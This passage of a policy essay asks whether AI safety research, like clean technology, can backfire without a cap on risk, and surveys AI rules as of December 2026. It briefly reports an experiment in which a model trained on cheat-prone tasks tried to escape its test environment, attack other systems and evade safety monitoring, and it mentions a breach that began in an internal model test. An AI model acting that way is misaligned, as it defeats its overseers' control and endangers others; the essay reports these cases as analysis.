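Safety is a cost to the developer in the forum argument but a benefit in the worry about deployability. Both can't be true of the same safeguard at the same time, but each may be true of different ones. RLHF made products more attractive, so companies had a reason to adopt it. Keeping a finished model off the market costs money, so a company under pressure may decline to do it. Nielsen's point about the market also applies here, since companies will probably pay for profitable safeguards themselves. That gives charities and governments more reason to fund the costly ones, or to back rules that require everyone to adopt them.

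The forum argument likewise supports spending more on lobbying and policy work, preferably without cutting research. If regulators required every developer to pass the same tests, the tests would slow the reckless developer too.

### What defenders of safety research reply

A common reply is that money and computing power determine the pace of AI, and that safety researchers are too few to change it much. One defender of safety work guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and took no care to avoid helping capabilities, they would speed up progress by less than 1 percent. The same person guessed that even a tenth more researchers working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3 percent, because they would partly duplicate one another's work and would still need computing power.

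These figures are also guesses, and an average can obscure a few very influential ideas, of which critics say RLHF is one. The reply is even weaker against the worry that safety work makes AI easier to deploy, because a safer product can attract the money that buys computing power. Christiano thought there was a stronger case against people who joined AI companies out of concern for safety and then helped to train large language models, because they were trying to make AI more capable and succeeded.

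Defenders also argue that companies would build powerful AI anyway, so safety methods mainly reduce the harm it does. Anthropic offers some evidence for the claim about reducing harm. It deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that its quality checks had flagged as open to cheating. In simulations, the model tried to escape from its test environment, attack other systems and evade safety monitoring. The original model and several of the company's public models misbehaved less.

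The experiment probably overstates the effect of the quality checks, since a company without them would train on a mixture of good and faulty tasks. It still suggests that the checks make a model of similar capability less dangerous. But it can't show that companies would have built and released their models as quickly without such checks, which is the part of the claim critics dispute.

Research that uncovers danger can strengthen the case for regulation. After reviewing its test records in July, Anthropic disclosed incidents it had missed when they happened. A follow-up letter published by the office of US Representative Casar complains that the earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months. It adds that nothing in Anthropic's reply to earlier questions suggests the company's own systems would ever have found the incidents. Anthropic now supports a lawful and verifiable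 way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace.

The incidents did more to produce this pressure than any planned programme of safety research, but Congress could ask about them only because the company had looked for them and published what it found. A company that expects an inquiry each time it reports a problem may look less carefully, unless the law requires it to look. Neither the letter nor Anthropic's support for coordination binds the company to slow down.

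## Which of the climate mechanisms apply to AI

AI safety research without a limit on risk resembles clean technology without a cap on emissions. Several writers have drawn lessons for AI from climate policy. Governments have favoured low-emission technology, and in *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose extending this approach to other fields by speeding up technologies that make others less dangerous or can replace them. They consider AI a promising case.

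It is harder to say whether the perverse effects of clean technology would also carry over to AI, because almost nobody has measured them there. For now, the comparison rests on analogy, which means asking what conditions each mechanism requires and whether AI development meets them.

| Mechanism | What it requires | Does AI development have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Early extraction | A finite stock that owners are saving for later | No, but companies may rush to act before a rule starts |
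| Disinvestment | Long-lived investments that a future policy would make unprofitable | Yes, in data centres |
| Rebound | A lower cost that leads people to use more | Yes |
| Displacement | A clean product that competes with the dirty one | Only sometimes |
| Cap | A legal limit on a total that inspectors can measure | For computing power it could, but AI risk has no agreed unit |

### Haste before expected rules

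An oil owner can sell sooner only because it was saving some oil for later. An AI developer that expects safer rivals in 2030 has no such stock to sell off before they arrive. Answering a customer's question today doesn't use up an answer the developer could have sold next year, and the developer can't save computing time for later by leaving its chips idle.

AI companies do hurry, but they do so because of rivalry, and they would hurry even if nobody expected any safety policy. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which companies see enormous value in being the first to build AI with general human-level abilities. As more companies enter the race, each shifts a larger share of its resources from safety to speed. Companies already going nearly as fast as they can have little room to speed up when they hear that a rule is coming.

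An expected rule can still cause some extra haste if those who act first escape it. The clearest example is Chinese internet companies' orders for Nvidia chips, which news reports in August 2023 put at about $5 billion and attributed partly to fear of tighter American export controls. Those controls followed in October, but chips last for years, so a buyer who gets them before a ban can keep using them afterwards. This is weak evidence that safety rules speed up AI, because the controls were meant to keep advanced chips out of China, and when Nvidia can't meet all its orders, supplying one buyer early makes another wait.

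Buyers also can't rush to stock up before a ban if existing rules already stop them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the US government had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since halted shipments to China of the H200, which the government had agreed to let it sell there. In November, Congress was debating a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies had little chance to stock up first.

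The European Union's AI Act created a different incentive, to release models slightly early. Its obligations for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, began to apply on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to qualify. One release proves little, but the exemption was probably not worth much, because developers replace their models within months and each new one has to comply from the start. A two-year-old model has few customers left, whereas an oil field may still hold most of its oil after two years. The European Commission also couldn't investigate or fine anyone under these rules until August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

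Expected rules could also slow AI down. A data centre, like an oil well, takes years to pay for itself, so a company that expects a strict limit on large models has a reason not to build one. The evidence for this is thin. The CCIA, an American technology trade group that campaigns against state AI laws, estimated that overriding them would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because companies would adopt AI faster and pay more tax. If that were right, state laws would be slowing AI a great deal. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

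In November 2026, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). These measures may provide a better test, because building records in places that expect similar ones should show whether companies start construction sooner or cancel their plans.

### Rebound from safer systems

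Of the climate mechanisms, rebound applies most directly to AI, because it requires only that people use more of something when it costs them less. The cost of using AI includes losses from its mistakes. Suppose a company gives an AI agent 10,000 tasks a month. Each task costs 50 cents in fees, 50 cents for a person to check the work, and an average of 10 cents in losses from serious mistakes, which still happen once in every 1,000 tasks. Suppose also that the company would double its use if the cost of a task halved.

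Safety research then halves the rate of serious mistakes. In the last row of the table, the agent is reliable enough to achieve this lower rate even if nobody checks its work. The last column measures rebound in mistakes instead of energy use.

| | Cost per task | Tasks a month | Serious mistakes | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | $1.10 | 10,000 | 10 | |
| Safer agent, same use | $1.05 | 10,000 | 5 | 0% |
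| Safer agent, more use, work still checked | $1.05 | 10,476 | 5.2 | 5% |
| Safer agent, more use, nobody checks | $0.55 | 20,000 | 10 | 100% |

Reducing mistakes alone hardly changes how much the company uses the agent, because mistakes were a small part of its costs. The rebound is large only when safety lets the company stop paying for something else, in this case the person checking. If halving the cost made the company more than double its use, the number of mistakes would end up higher than before. These numbers are invented, and how strongly real companies respond is unknown, but the example gives some reason to be more suspicious of research that replaces human supervision, or that makes a product acceptable to release, as RLHF may have done for ChatGPT, than of research that makes a supervised system slightly more reliable.

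Unlike a driver, who pays for all her fuel, the company pays only for mistakes that hurt it. If customers or strangers bear the loss, halving the mistakes doesn't make the agent cheaper to use, so there is no rebound through this channel. But the company then has little reason to choose the safer agent. A law that made the company pay for all the harm would reduce its use of the agent from the start, much as a fuel tax reduces driving.

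### When a safer design could replace a riskier one

Solar farms usually compete with coal plants, so a customer who buys from one doesn't need the other. AI safety work rarely competes with AI development in this way. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* illustrates the difference with a joke about a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace belong to one friendly "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties. In AI, two of the biggest safety teams actually work at DeepMind and OpenAI, which the essay calls the two biggest companies advancing AI's abilities.

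Most of what safety teams at AI companies produce goes into their companies' own models. This work is more like a filter on a coal plant's chimney than a wind farm. A filter can make the plant much cleaner, but the plant keeps its customers and may gain some who had objected to the smoke. Displacement doesn't apply here, because there is no separate clean product to replace the existing one.

Substitution applies to AI when a safer system can do the same job as a riskier one. A drug company that needs to predict the shapes of proteins can use a program that does only that, instead of a general agent with internet access. If the narrow program gets cheaper, the company may use the agent less. As with clean and fossil energy, a lower price for the safer system reduces use of the riskier one only if buyers switch between the two more readily than they increase their total use of AI.

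That seems most likely for fixed, well-defined tasks. Customers often pay for a general agent because they don't know in advance what they will need. The agent may also be able to run the narrow program itself. Improving the program would then make the agent more useful, just as cheap solar power by day can make a factory's gas-fired power at night more valuable.

A kilowatt-hour from a solar farm is identical to one from a coal plant, so a low enough price can win over the buyer when the sun is shining. AI systems differ in what they can do, and a safer one that is a few months behind may lose customers even at a lower price. A safer design with the same general abilities would be a stronger competitor. Sandbrink and colleagues' emphasis on the relative timing of technologies makes sense because companies build software and habits around whatever system they adopt first.

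### What could act as a cap

A government could limit the computing power that a developer uses to train a model. Computing power is relatively easy to count, and in Trammell's model a ceiling on capability makes further safety work reduce the risk. But a fixed limit on computing power would allow more capable models as training methods improved. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a limit of 10^27 operations would allow a model that would originally have needed 8 × 10^27. The government would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability steady.

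Such a limit can also leak. Lau and colleagues report that Chinese developers that couldn't buy restricted chips rented access to them through data centres in other countries, and that the US government issued a rule on this loophole only in November 2026.

Governments could instead require a licence for each model, and grant it only if the developer presents a convincing safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. This limits risk more directly, but only for one system at a time. Suppose regulators accept a 1 percent chance that a system causes a catastrophe. If they license 10 such systems and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6 percent. If safety research makes the standard easier to meet and they license 30, the chance rises to 26 percent. Total petrol use can grow in the same way under a fixed efficiency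 standard, but not under a cap on total emissions.

Nobody knows how to write an equivalent cap for AI. An inspector can calculate a power station's CO2 from the fuel it burns, and a tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted. AI risk has no such unit. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that certain kinds of AI behaviour will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The definition specifies the harm but not how likely it has to be. One developer might consider a 1 in 1,000 chance material, while another might set the threshold at 1 in 20. Without a common measure, regulators can't issue permits for a fixed amount of risk, and researchers can't tell whether riskier behaviour has cancelled 40 percent or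 140 percent of a safety improvement.

### What the law required in December 2026

None of the main AI laws and agreements sets a maximum level of risk or computing power for the most advanced models.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Who judges whether the risk is acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Address risks of large-scale harm | The developer first, but the Commission can intervene |
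| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Much the same, plus registration | The developer |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Starts at the beginning of 2027 | Similar, plus independent audits | Probably the developer, with auditors checking compliance |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight | The developer |

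New York came closest to setting a limit on risk. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". In March 2026, before the law took effect, she signed amendments that removed this ban and a requirement for annual independent audits.

The remaining requirement looks a little like a licence. From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate an advanced model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). But the statement covers owners, addresses and contact details, not the safety of the model. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the fees it owes. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26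 operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These thresholds determine who has to report (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*), but they don't limit how large a model can be.

Developers will, however, have to keep their own promises. The law requires each large developer to publish a framework that defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes what it does when a model may reach them (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026). The maximum penalty for breaking the framework is $1 million the first time and $3 million after that (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*). A developer could thus bind itself to a limit, but it can also loosen that limit if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development from its own policy in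 February 2026, and the New York law would not prevent a similar decision.

The EU has much stronger powers than New York. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. A large company can simply pay a fine as small as New York's, so the fine works more like a very low carbon price than like a limit.

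If developers expect the Commission to remove dangerous models from the market, these powers could act as a ceiling even without a numerical limit. That depends on how the Commission uses them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on subjects including model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents. An open letter, summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, urges the Commission to go further by conducting evaluations and, if necessary, imposing fines and removing models from the market. The letter also warns that the strictest obligations depend on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build up its capacity to check claims such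 as how much computing power they used.

The White House accord adds little to this. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to the controls in the table, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass their audits at very different levels of risk. Illinois, by contrast, will legally require independent audits, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* identifies as the main difference from the New York law. These audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but the company could still write a lenient one.

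Climate policy also developed piecemeal. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* observes that carbon pricing has proved hard to enact and that most progress has come from a mixture of subsidies, standards and research grants. It suggests that AI safety may have to rely on a similar mixture.

However, weak rules can reduce safety if they apply only to the specialist companies that adapt general-purpose AI for particular uses, according to a model of these companies and general-purpose AI developers in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). The EU has so far avoided that arrangement. It already enforces its rules for general-purpose models but has delayed those for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*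 (2026).

Congress is considering stronger proposals, including bans on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but none is law. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It would not set limits that developers have to respect in advance. It would also cover only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach of Hugging Face in July began during an internal OpenAI test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that helped to prompt it.
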